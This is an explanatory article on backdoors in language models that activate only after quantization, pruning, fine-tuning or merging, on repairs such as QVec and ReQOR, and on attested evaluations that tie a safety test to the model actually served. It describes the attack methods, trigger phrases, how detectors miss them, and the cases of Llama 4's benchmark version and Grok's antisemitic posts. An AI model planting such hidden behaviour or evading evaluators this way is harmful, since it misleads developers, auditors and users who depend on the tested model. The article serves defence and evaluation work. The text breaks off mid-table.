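Whoever converts Larkfield's chatbot Heron to GGUF usually rounds its weights, so the model people run differs slightly from the one Larkfield tested. This normally reduces quality only a little. But an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and turns malicious when rounded, even if the person rounding it is honest and leaves the chat template alone. Egashira, Vero and colleagues first demonstrated this on large language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), following similar attacks on image classifiers.

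### Two weights and a refusal

In its simplest form, quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

rounded weight = s × round(w/s).

If the step size s is 0.1, a weight of 0.54 becomes 0.1 × round(5.4) = 0.5. The file stores the whole number 5 for this weight and stores the step size once per block of weights. Full-precision models usually store 16 bits per weight, and compressed ones 8 or 4.

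Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and refuses a harmful request if w₁ − w₂ exceeds 0.05. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, the difference is 0.08 and the model refuses. If compression rounds the weights to one decimal place, both become 0.5, so the difference is 0 and the compressed model complies.

Any weight between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5. All pairs of weights in this range therefore share one compressed form, however they behave at full precision:

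| w₁ | w₂ | Difference | At full precision | After rounding to 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | Refuses | Complies |
| 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.06 | Refuses | Complies |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | Complies | Complies |
| 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.06 | Complies | Complies |

If you plot these pairs as points in a square, those that refuse fill one corner, which covers an eighth of the area. An evaluator who tests the first pair in the table at full precision learns nothing about the compressed model. Testing the compressed model doesn't show how the original behaves either. For example, a model with weights of 0.56 and 0.54 complies at full precision, but refuses when the weights are rounded to 0.6 and 0.5.

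A real model has billions of weights, each with its own interval, so the square becomes a box with billions of dimensions. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, define the box of a model M as

E(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)},

where Q is the rounding. They prove that two models in the same box can behave differently. If one weight moves within its interval, the model's output can change, but the compressed version stays exactly the same. The proof doesn't say how large the difference can be. Experiments have to show whether the box of a malicious model also contains one that looks harmless.

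### Secure code and friendly forces

A model can write secure code when evaluated at full precision and insecure code once compressed. Egashira and colleagues attacked StarCoder-3B, a model that writes code, and tested it for four kinds of Python vulnerability. At full precision, the attacked model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the original, so a user who cared about security would have preferred it. After 8-bit rounding, it wrote secure code 2.8% of the time. On HumanEval, which tests whether code works, the compressed model scored 19.8% and the original 20.2%, so a user who checked only whether the compressed model's code worked would have noticed little difference.

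Dardini and colleagues studied the translation of military messages from English to Ukrainian. They attacked two models so that compression would make them swap friend and foe, for example by turning "friendly forces" into "hostile forces". BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its words with those of a reference translation.

| Model | Version | Friend–foe terms inverted | BLEU |
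|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 16-bit | 0.00% | 22.87 |
| | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| | 4-bit | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 16-bit | 0.00% | 33.42 |
| | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| | 4-bit | 85.02% | 31.30 |

The 4-bit M2M100 inverted most of the terms that mattered but lost only about two BLEU points, because one wrong word in a sentence barely affects the score.

In a second experiment, two small chat models summarised political texts, and a separate classifier placed the summaries on a left–right scale from 0 to 1. Compression moved Llama-3.2-1B to the right by 0.29 at 8 bits and 0.33 at 4 bits, and Gemma-3-1B by 0.22 and 0.24. These shifts are relative to the full-precision versions, which the researchers had tuned on left-leaning texts, so they don't show how far to the right the compressed versions ended up.

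These results show that the attack is possible, but the exact percentages are less certain. The military messages were synthetic, and their small, regular vocabulary may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be in real radio traffic. Each figure comes from a single run, and all four models have only about a billion parameters. Even at full precision, the attacked translation models lost 5 to 6 BLEU points and the attacked chat models lost 4 to 7 percentage points on questions about politics and law, so a buyer with strict quality requirements might have rejected them.

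The effect also depends on the compression method. When Dardini and colleagues prepared NLLB for one 8-bit format, the model inverted 83.99% of terms in that format, 46.33% in the 4-bit format NF4, and 5.12% in two other 4-bit formats. M2M100's inversion rate fell from 86.44% to 5.46% under NF4. That drop may simply mean the model stopped translating properly, since its BLEU score on a neutral benchmark was only 8.64 under NF4.

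An attacker who publishes a model for strangers has to guess which compression format they will choose, while an insider at a supplier may know. Guessing isn't very hard, because a few formats are much more popular than the rest. When Egashira and colleagues attacked StarCoder-3B, the model wrote insecure code in all three formats they tested.

### Repair by task arithmetic

Since the full-precision model behaves well, a user could try to bring the compressed model closer to it. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, proposed a simple way of doing this in June. It borrows from task arithmetic, which treats the difference between two sets of weights as a skill that one can add to a model or subtract from it. Their method, QVec, treats the change caused by rounding as an unwanted skill and subtracts some of it in advance. If W stands for the original weights, the method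 computes

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

and then rounds W′ instead of W. The number α sets the strength of the correction.

In the example with two weights, rounding changes 0.54 by −0.04 and 0.46 by +0.04. With α = 0.3, QVec moves the weights to 0.552 and 0.448, which round to 0.6 and 0.4. The difference between them is now 0.2, so the compressed model refuses. With α = 0.2, the weights become 0.548 and 0.452, which both still round to 0.5, so the compressed model complies.

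The example also shows why the repair reduces accuracy. The original weight of 0.54 is closer to 0.5 than to 0.6, so QVec has replaced a small rounding error with a larger one. It does this to every weight whose rounding error exceeds s/(2(1 + α)), including weights unrelated to any attack. If the weights are spread evenly between the steps, α = 0.3 moves about 23% of them to the second-nearest value.

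QVec needs the full-precision model and a small set of questions for measuring accuracy, but no retraining. To choose α, the method discards values that reduce accuracy too much, then picks the remaining value that leaves the attack least successful. This is awkward because users can only measure the attack's success if they already know what malicious behaviour to look for.

Yang and colleagues tested the repair on Gemma-2B, which an attacker had trained to mention a particular brand after compression. The 8-bit version mentioned the brand in 92.9% of its answers before the repair and 0.07% afterwards, the same rate as the unattacked model. The repair worked less well on a model that refused harmless requests after compression. In one 4-bit format, the repair cut the refusal rate from 60.7% to 10.3%, while adding random noise to the weights cut it to 3.73%.

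The loss of accuracy ranged from slight to serious. In the brand experiment, Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%, fell from 39.3% to 38.2% in the 8-bit format and from 38.9% to 31.9% in NF4. For one image classifier, no value of α kept accuracy above 98% of its previous level, so the method fell back to α = 0, which means no repair.

### Repair by correcting the outputs

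In November, *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) introduced a method of the same name that leaves the rounded weights unchanged and corrects what the model computes with them. The method works in four steps.

1. Run the compressed model on 50 harmless prompts and record the input to each layer.
2. Feed the same inputs to the full-precision version of that layer and record how the two outputs differ. Using identical inputs separates the layer's own rounding error from errors that earlier layers have passed on.
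3. Find the directions in which the outputs differ most.
4. Add a small adapter to the compressed layer that restores the full-precision output along those directions.

The repaired output of a layer for input z is

Q(z) + P(F(z) − Q(z)),

where F and Q are the full-precision and compressed versions of the layer, and P keeps only the chosen directions. In the toy model, the only output is w₁ − w₂, which is 0.08 at full precision and 0 after rounding. ReQOR adds the missing 0.08, and the model refuses again although both weights are still 0.5.

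A user needs the full-precision model to build the adapters but not to run the repaired model. The procedure involves no training, and the user doesn't have to know whether anyone attacked the model or what the attack does. The main drawback is the extra memory it uses. Averaged over four models and three formats, the compressed models took up 2.81 GiB. Restoring 32 directions per layer raised this to 2.90 GiB, and restoring every direction found raised it to 4.90 GiB. The full-precision models took up 9.74 GiB.

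When restoring directions in a layer with thousands of outputs, choosing the right ones matters more than the number restored. In one experiment, a compressed Gemma model complied with 88.89% of harmful requests. Restoring the 32 strongest directions reduced this to 0%, while restoring 32 random ones left it at 85.42%.

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR against three related attacks on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With every direction restored, the average attack success rate fell below 4% in most settings. The worst result was for a Qwen model that refused harmless requests, where the rate fell from 39.56% to 11.34%. ReQOR also recovered some of the quality lost to rounding, raising MMLU scores by 0.89 to 3.20 points. QVec suppressed the attacks about as well but lowered MMLU scores by 4.87 to 11.44 points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages QVec because the researchers fixed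 α at 0.3 for every model instead of choosing it to protect accuracy. They reasoned that a real user couldn't observe the attack's success.

The methods differed much more clearly under a different type of attack. This attack plants a few very large weights in the model, which increases the step size for the other weights in the same block, so many of them round to zero. The test included two older remedies, random noise and QuantGuard, which optimises the direction in which each weight rounds.

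| Remedy | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.17% | 63.40% |
| Random noise | 58.67% | 62.02% |
| QVec | 65.58% | 62.25% |
| QuantGuard | 69.42% | 63.29% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 6.92% | 63.58% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.33% | 63.95% |

The toy model suggests why QVec fails here. Suppose a large weight raises the step size from 0.1 to 2, so that 0.54 and 0.46 both round to 0. With α = 0.3, QVec moves them to 0.702 and 0.598, which still round to 0. ReQOR adds back the missing output regardless of step size.

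ReQOR is the stronger of the two repairs on this evidence, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker could try to make the two versions of each layer agree on harmless prompts and differ elsewhere, so that ReQOR would find little to correct with its 50 prompts. Both repairs also depend on the full-precision model being harmless, and if it isn't, ReQOR restores the harmful behaviour.

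### Testing the version that will run

A simpler remedy is to test the compressed model itself. In the toy example, an evaluator who tests the model with weights 0.5 and 0.5 sees it comply and rejects it. Dardini and colleagues conclude that testing the exact compressed versions would have exposed the attack in all their experiments. The evaluator only has to run the tests again, and doesn't need a full-precision copy or a theory of how the attack works.

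Testing doesn't repair anything, and it finds only the behaviour that the tests look for. A hospital that checks the compressed Heron's medical answers wouldn't discover that it mistranslates military messages. The behaviour can also be hidden behind a second trigger, in addition to compression. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared a Llama model that, after compression to NF4, answered in Chinese for 95% of prompts containing a certain three-word phrase and for none of those without it. Ordinary test questions wouldn't have revealed this behaviour. ReQOR may have an advantage here because its user doesn't need to know what to look for, but Seo and colleagues didn't test it on models with a trigger phrase.

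Developers can test the compressed versions they publish, but not the many that users make. One volunteer offered 23 compressed versions of a single small Qwen model. Even versions in the same format can have different weights, because some formats use sample texts to decide how to round. Zhan and colleagues compressed an attacked Llama model with the same 4-bit method but four different collections of sample texts. The resulting versions inserted the attacker's keyword into 16%, 82%, 94% and 95% of their answers. A developer who had tested only the first version would have badly underestimated the danger to users of the others.

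The computer used to compress a model can also affect the resulting file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* compared two common types of processor, using the software's default settings. In three of four formats, the two processors produced different files from the same model because they rounded intermediate results differently. Changing one compiler setting made the files match across processors in all four formats, with almost no loss of quality.

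Users who compress a model themselves also have difficulty testing it. They often compress it because their computer can't run the original, which makes it hard to compare the two versions or build ReQOR's adapters. Few have a set of safety tests.

Larkfield could avoid much of this by compressing Heron into the popular formats, testing each version and signing it. If the safety test has 500 questions and there are 23 versions, the company has to collect and score 11,500 answers, which it can automate. Users would then download a tested file instead of making their own, and the digest in the test report would tell them whether they had the right one. (If they use Heron through an online service, they also need proof of which version the service is running.)

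Somebody could check a volunteer's compressed file by repeating the compression and comparing the results, but the published information alone is rarely enough to do this at present. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded everything needed to rebuild its file exactly. For 148 of them, the original weights and any sample data were available, but the record of the software and its settings was missing. This gap looks fixable, since supplying the missing settings in a trial on eight files from four repositories reproduced seven of them exactly on one type of processor.

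Accepting a file that is only close to the rebuilt one would be risky. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1.1 billion of them stored in a 4-bit format, an attacker could hide about two million small changes among the 4-bit weights if the verifier has to allow for differences between ordinary computers. Even an exact match shows only that the volunteer compressed the model honestly. If the developer designed the original weights to change behavior when compressed, honest compression will produce that change, so someone still has to test the compressed model.

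Users who insist on compressing a model themselves could at least run a short set of test prompts and compare the answers with the full-precision version's published answers. An independent laboratory should choose the prompts, since a malicious developer would choose ones that both versions answer the same way.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing its less important weights, raises the same problem. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, attacked a Qwen model so that it complied with 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning and up to 95.7% afterwards. They also tried to counter the attack by guiding the pruning with examples of proper refusals. With one pruning method, this reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen from 86.7% to 3.7%, with some loss of quality. With another, the rate fell only from 93.0% to 90.3%.

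An attacker can combine these triggers in one model. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues built models that turned malicious whether the user quantized them, pruned them or merged them with another model. They tried 13 such changes on four models with three kinds of malicious behaviour, and the attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of the 156 combinations. That threshold is low, and the results varied widely. In the most popular 4-bit GGUF format, the attacker's keyword appeared in 92% of one model's answers and 10% of another's. But for the two models they report in most detail, the rate before any change was at most 6%.

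Fine-tuning on harmless data can also trigger the change. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared a Llama model that complied with 3.1% of harmful requests. After the kind of fine-tuning users typically do, it complied with between 55.5% and 94.7%, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning also raised the unattacked model's compliance rate, but only to between 11.0% and 42.7%.

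This trigger is less reliable if the new training data counteract the planted behaviour, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. For example, Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a smaller Llama model to insert advertisements. It did so in 48.3% of its answers after fine-tuning on medical questions, but in only 0.1% after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers. An attacker who publishes the model widely needs only some users to choose data that trigger the behaviour. Those users have to test the result themselves, because the fine-tuned model doesn't exist until they train it, often on data that the developer never sees.

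## Safe models that become unsafe when merged

Users also change tested models by combining them. A hospital that runs Larkfield's chatbot Heron might install two adapters published by volunteers, one to help it recognise more drug names and one to make it write in plainer language. Heron can pass a safety test with either adapter installed but fail the same test with both. Weaker versions of this problem arise by accident, and researchers have repeatedly produced it on purpose since 2025.

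### How merging works

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores two thin tables of numbers for each layer and multiplies them to get the changes to the base model's weights. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 32 holds 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Let W₀ be the base model's weights and Δᵢ the change that adapter i makes to them. Merging computes a weighted sum:

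W = W₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₙΔₙ.

Each λᵢ scales the corresponding change. If every λ is 1, the merged model receives every change in full. With two adapters and both λs at ½, it is the average of the two adapted models. The formula also works for complete fine-tuned models, because subtracting the base model's weights from theirs gives Δᵢ. Two popular variants edit the changes before merging. TIES drops the small ones and resolves sign conflicts, while DARE drops some at random and scales up the rest.

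Merging is popular because it needs no training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, count over 160 merged models derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

Suppose Heron's refusals depend on a single number r, and it refuses a harmful request whenever r is above 0.5. The original Heron has r = 1.0, and each of the hospital's two adapters lowers r by 0.3 as a side effect.

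| Model | r | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1.0 | Refuses |
| With the drug-name adapter | 0.7 | Refuses |
| With the plain-language adapter | 0.7 | Refuses |
| With both at full strength | 0.4 | Complies |
| With both at half strength | 0.7 | Refuses |

Averaging is safe here because the average of two numbers above 0.5 is also above 0.5. But real models don't have a single cut-off. If Heron refused whenever r was above 0.5 or below −0.5, versions with r = 1 and r = −1 would both refuse, but the model made by averaging them would have r = 0 and comply.

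### Merging without an attacker

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models with their base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on the toxicity benchmark ToxiGen fell to about the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This is a fair answer to the worry that merging gives the public new dangers, although the example with r = 1 and r = −1 shows that a merge can be worse than both its parts. The argument is less reassuring for a hospital that expected the merged model to refuse the same requests as the tuned model.

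In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues found that one misaligned model can compromise a merge with well-behaved ones. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues instead took two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT that they had tuned for safety and merged them in four ways. One model graded the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other refused attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

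| Model | Correct harm grades | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Four merged models | 0.6% to 12.9% | 81.1% to 85.3% |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but graded harm worse than random guessing, which would score 25%. The two sets of changes hardly conflicted in direction, but the refusing model's were four to five times as large in each layer and outweighed the grading model's. They were probably larger in part because the refusing model had far more training data.

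When the researchers gave both models the same amount of data, the refusing model alone refused 77.0% of attacks, and the merged models refused between 29.2% and 69.2%. Merging reduced safety with no attacker involved, but the grading model had never learned to refuse, so this doesn't show that merging two safe models can produce an unsafe one. The result also comes from a single pair of small models. In the first experiment, an average score would have hidden the damage to grading. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting the worst result on any task as well as the average.

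Harmless adapters can also interfere with a model's ordinary skills. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its score on programming tasks fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, the mathematics score was 70.5% and the programming score was 56.1%.

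They had first excluded two defective adapters. One changed almost nothing. The other's Hugging Face page described it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3 as its base. In a repeat of the experiment, adding it to the four good adapters cut the mathematics score from 61.5% to 38.1%, although a signature on that adapter would still have verified.

None of this makes merging dangerous in general. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes developers who merge models to make them safer. It adds that a merged model's safety may vary by capability, so evaluators should look at more than a total score.

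### Attacks that need a merge

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes MergeBackdoor, an attack that makes a merged model misclassify inputs containing a trigger. The trigger worked no better than random guessing before merging, and nearly every time afterwards. The tests covered image classifiers, text classifiers and language models, with twelve datasets. In their slides, Wang and colleagues contrast this attack, in which the models are harmless until combined, with earlier ones, in which a single bad model compromises the merged model.

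*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes two adapters that together make a model stop refusing harmful requests, without a trigger. Each adapter also worked as advertised, one by teaching the model to write like Shakespeare and the other by improving its mathematics. With either adapter alone, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 0.0% of the test requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. With both, it gave harmful answers to 100.0% according to one automated judge and 91.1% according to another. Llama3-8B reached 98.2%. Rates were lower on HarmBench, a harder collection that the researchers had not used in training.

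Merging either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter left the model's refusals largely intact, so the attack depends on the user installing the matching pair. An attacker can encourage this by recommending the two together in the adapters' model cards.

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (April 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced TrojanMerge, which spreads the harm over two complete models. They tested it on pairs from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using AdvBench's 520 requests. Merging the unmodified pairs gave harmful-response rates of 1.9%, 3.1% and 24.0%, compared with 71.9%, 81.0% and 85.4% for the modified pairs.

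Where the paper doesn't specify the merge settings, Li and colleagues chose those that produced the most harm, so these figures could overstate the risk to a typical user. Any overstatement is probably small, because the attack was strongest when the merge applied the combined changes at full scale, which is a natural choice. Scaling the changes down or giving one model most of the weight weakened it. With a 90:10 split, the Mistral rate fell to 46.9%.

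All three attacks require the user to merge components that the attacker prepared together. Chen and colleagues removed that requirement in October 2026. They modified one model and merged it with models they had not modified. The modified model never gave a harmful answer on its own, with or without the trigger phrase. After merging, it gave harmful answers to 85.8% to 95.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Merges of unmodified models stayed below 7%. This attack is more practical because the victim only has to merge the modified model with another model built on the same base model.

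### Did the parts look safe?

Li and colleagues describe the modified models as comparable in safety to the originals, but their measurements support this for only three of the six. The table also gives the change in each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | Harmful responses, original | Harmful responses, modified | MMLU, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, first | 3.1% | 26.3% | −7.6 |
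| Llama 2, second | 8.1% | 29.0% | −10.2 |
| Llama 3, first | 1.0% | 23.3% | −8.5 |
| Llama 3, second | 1.9% | 3.1% | −5.3 |
| Mistral, first | 25.0% | 23.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral, second | 21.9% | 26.2% | −14.4 |

The first Llama 2 model's harmful responses rose from about 16 in 520 to about 137, which anyone who ran the same test on the original and modified versions would have noticed. The two Mistral models look normal on this test but lost the most on MMLU. Only the second Llama 3 model comes close to passing both comparisons, and an evaluator who rejected its partner would still have stopped the attack.

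These comparisons require the original model. A platform that set one pass mark for every model would have to allow more than 25% harmful responses to admit the ordinary Mistral model, but a limit of 30% would admit all six modified models. A rise in harmful responses is also weak evidence of malice, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that fine-tuning an ordinary model on harmless data can have the same effect. A cautious user could still reject such a model without deciding whether anyone had tampered with it.

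*Colluding LoRA* supports the claim better. Its two adapters stayed close to the base model on harmful requests, MMLU and general language prediction. PEFTGuard, a program that looks for backdoors in adapter weights, classified both as benign, but PEFTGuard's training data contained nothing similar. Another method, SafeLoRA, scored them between a harmless adapter and a harmful one, too close to either for the scores to be useful.

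With either adapter alone, the model still refused, but harmful answers were more probable than in the base model, much as r fell from 1.0 to 0.7 in the toy example. A check that measured these probabilities might catch this faint sign, which a count of refusals misses. Nobody has yet shown that such a check could distinguish these adapters from harmless ones.

In MergeBackdoor, too, Wang and colleagues report that even the best-informed detectors they tried found nothing wrong with the component models before merging. However, their result mainly concerns wrong classifications triggered by a particular input, so it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would still refuse harmful requests after merging.

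Chen and colleagues most clearly compare a part with the whole. They used BEAT, a detector that checks individual requests for signs of a backdoor trigger, and measured how often it ranked a request with the trigger as more suspicious than one without, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Model family | Modified model alone | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.4% | 96.3% |
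| Qwen-3.5-9B | 51.1% | 100.0% |

The same detector was nearly useless on the part and very good on the merged model, because the backdoor works only after merging.

### The number of combinations

To test every merge of n adapters in advance, a platform would have to test many combinations, including n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 1,000 adapters, that makes 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. That many adapters is realistic for one popular base model. According to Aharon and colleagues, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) drew on about 1,000 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

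Suppose one safety test takes ten minutes on one processor.

| What the platform tests | Number of tests | One processor | 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 1,000 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| Every pair | 499,500 | 9.5 years | 3.5 days |
| Every triple | 166,167,000 | About 3,160 years | About 3.2 years |

A large platform could test every pair of adapters for one base model. *Colluding LoRA* calls exhaustive testing of combinations computationally intractable, which is true of testing every possible subset, since 1,000 adapters have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Pairs are the most important combinations to test because, in the paper's experiments, splitting the harm between two adapters reduced each one's harmfulness to about the base model's level, and a fourth adapter added almost no concealment.

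Testing every pair once would not be enough, because users choose their own merging methods and strengths. For 1,000 adapters, testing four methods at five strengths would turn 499,500 tests into almost ten million. Each new adapter then adds 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples. Users may also merge a public adapter with a private one that the platform has never seen. The number of possible combinations grows the same way for agent skills.

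A platform could start by testing pairs of models whose model cards recommend using them together, since an attacker has to get users to install both. It could also test every merged model that someone uploads, which takes one test per upload.

The hospital's task is much smaller because it has only one model to test, a merged Heron with known adapters, strengths and merging method. In the toy example, it would measure r = 0.4, see Heron comply, and reject the merge without needing to know which adapter caused the problem. As with compression, it has to test the exact version it will run and repeat the test after any change. If the hospital lets staff switch adapters on and off, it has more models to test. Five adapters allow 31 combinations and ten allow 1,023, so the hospital should permit only the combinations it has tested.

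### What a test of the merged model can miss

Testing the merged model with ordinary harmful requests would expose some of these attacks and miss others:

| Attack | Parts alone | Merged, no trigger | Merged, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding LoRA | Close to the base model | Up to 100.0% harmful | No trigger needed |
| TrojanMerge | 3.1% to 29.0% harmful | 71.9% to 85.4% harmful | No trigger needed |
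| Chen and colleagues | 0% harmful | 0% to 17.5% harmful | 85.8% to 95.8% harmful |
| MergeBackdoor | Trigger works at chance level | Normal performance | Trigger works nearly every time |

A hospital that merged the modified Qwen model and tested it without the trigger would have seen no harmful answers. BEAT could help once the model is in use, because it examines each incoming request, including the attacker's. BEAT's good results don't mean that an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could find the backdoor before deployment.

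Few defences address merging specifically. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) counts only a few against backdoors and proposes another. Earlier defences estimate the weight change that carries the backdoor and subtract it, but that change is hard to separate from the weights the model needs to work normally.

Another defence, safety-aware merging, uses safety data to choose how much weight each model gets. When Li and colleagues tried it on their modified models, it gave nearly all the weight to one model. They count this as a failure, and it is one for a user who wanted both models' skills, but it may not be a safety failure. The merged model would behave much like one of the modified models alone, and those gave harmful answers at most 29.0% of the time. The lopsided weighting is also a useful warning against merging the two models.

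Adjusting the merge settings gives unreliable protection. When Li and colleagues used DARE to discard 80% of the changes at random, the harmful-response rate for Llama 3 fell to 14.2%, but Mistral's stayed above 63% at every setting they tried. Scaling the combined changes to 0.4 of their full size reduced the Llama 3 rate to 20.0%, but would also weaken the skills the user wanted to add.

Checking where adapters come from takes little effort and prevents accidents. Aharon and colleagues test whether an adapter names the right base model and whether it changes the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 6 of 80 adapters sampled from search results passed for the intended model. Most of the others failed because they were made for a different base model or version, with which they may work well. The researchers acknowledge that a malicious adapter can easily pass both checks. Chen and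 colleagues advise developers to get models from trusted sources, such as the official repositories of large technology companies. This would make their attack much harder but would also rule out most of the volunteers' adapters that make merging attractive.

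## Attested evaluations and the model that is actually served

A hospital that merges adapters on its own computers can test the exact files it will run. Most users have no files to test, because they send questions to a model on somebody else's servers and get back only text. Suppose Larkfield publishes a safety report on Heron and sells online access to it. The hospital, or a regulator, then needs to know whether the system Larkfield serves today is the one in the report.

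Even when an evaluation is attested, the service may run a different model, or it may run the evaluated model inside code that has changed since the evaluation. Statements by the companies involved document one case of each from 2025.

### Llama 4 and Grok

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The score ranked second, but it came from an experimental chat version that Meta had optimised for conversation, as a note in the announcement acknowledged. Users could not download that version. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also added the released model to its ranking, where it came 32nd. A signature on the released weights would still have been valid. If Meta had also published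 the digest of the ranked version, anyone could have seen that the two versions differed.

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it described as independent of the language model. It said that for about 16 hours, outdated instructions had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Outsiders could not confirm this account, but if it is right, the weights stayed the same throughout, so neither checking their digest nor testing the model alone would have revealed the problem.

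### What a trusted execution environment attests

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read and change everything in memory. An operator could swap models between two questions without the customer being able to tell. A trusted execution environment removes this control from the operator's software. The processor sets aside and encrypts part of its memory, and stops the rest of the computer from reading it. Early versions protected a single program, while newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, which leaves more room for a model.

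The protected area, or enclave, can also prove to a remote party what it is running. This process, called remote attestation, has five steps.

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and records the digests.
2. The software creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave.
3. The hardware signs the digests and the new public key with a secret key of its own, which is meant never to leave the chip.
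4. The user checks this signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the digests with those of a program whose source code is public.
5. The user encrypts messages with the enclave's public key, so that only this program can read them.

The fourth step helps only if somebody has read the public source code. Otherwise the user knows which program is running but not what it does.

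### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses enclaves to connect a safety test with the answers that users later receive. The design also addresses both sides' concerns about an audit. Larkfield doesn't want to hand over Heron's weights, and the auditor doesn't want Larkfield to see the test questions and train on them.

1. Agree on the test. The auditor and a regulator settle the test code C and the test data D.
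2. Load everything. Larkfield and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then upload the model M and the test in encrypted form. Neither sees the other's files.
3. Run the test. The enclave runs it in a further isolated compartment, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't tamper with the measurements. The output is a single result R, such as a refusal rate of 97%.
4. Sign the result. The hardware signs a record that contains h(M), h(C), h(D) and R, along with the digests of the enclave's own software.
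5. Publish the record in a public log.
6. Serve the model. A new enclave fetches the record from the log, and Larkfield loads a model into it. The enclave hashes this model and stops if the digest isn't h(M).
7. Let the user verify. Each answer x to a prompt p comes with a fresh attestation that links h(M), p, x and R.

If Larkfield tried to load a cheaper model in step 6, the enclave would not start the service. Larkfield could still answer from an ordinary server, but those answers would lack a valid attestation, and a hospital that checked would notice. The hospital can also keep the attestation for a harmful answer and show the regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

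The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The enclave had limited memory and no GPU, so they used a version with weights rounded to 4 bits. Each of three benchmarks had 500 prompts.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
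| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. By their own prices, that is the ratio for an ordinary processor, and the ratio for the enclave is about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave multiplies the price by only 2.2. They expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost as little as five times the normal price, but they note that such protection did not yet extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

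This expense and delay matter much less for the test than for the service. A test of 500 prompts with 100-token answers costs $2.90 in the enclave and takes seven and a half hours, which is manageable for any developer. But a user would wait almost three minutes for an attested answer of 300 tokens. A developer might therefore attest the test but not the service, and the hospital would again have to trust Larkfield about which model it runs.

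### What the attestation leaves out

| What the hospital wants to know | Does the attestation settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the model that answered also take the test? | Yes, if both records contain the same h(M) |
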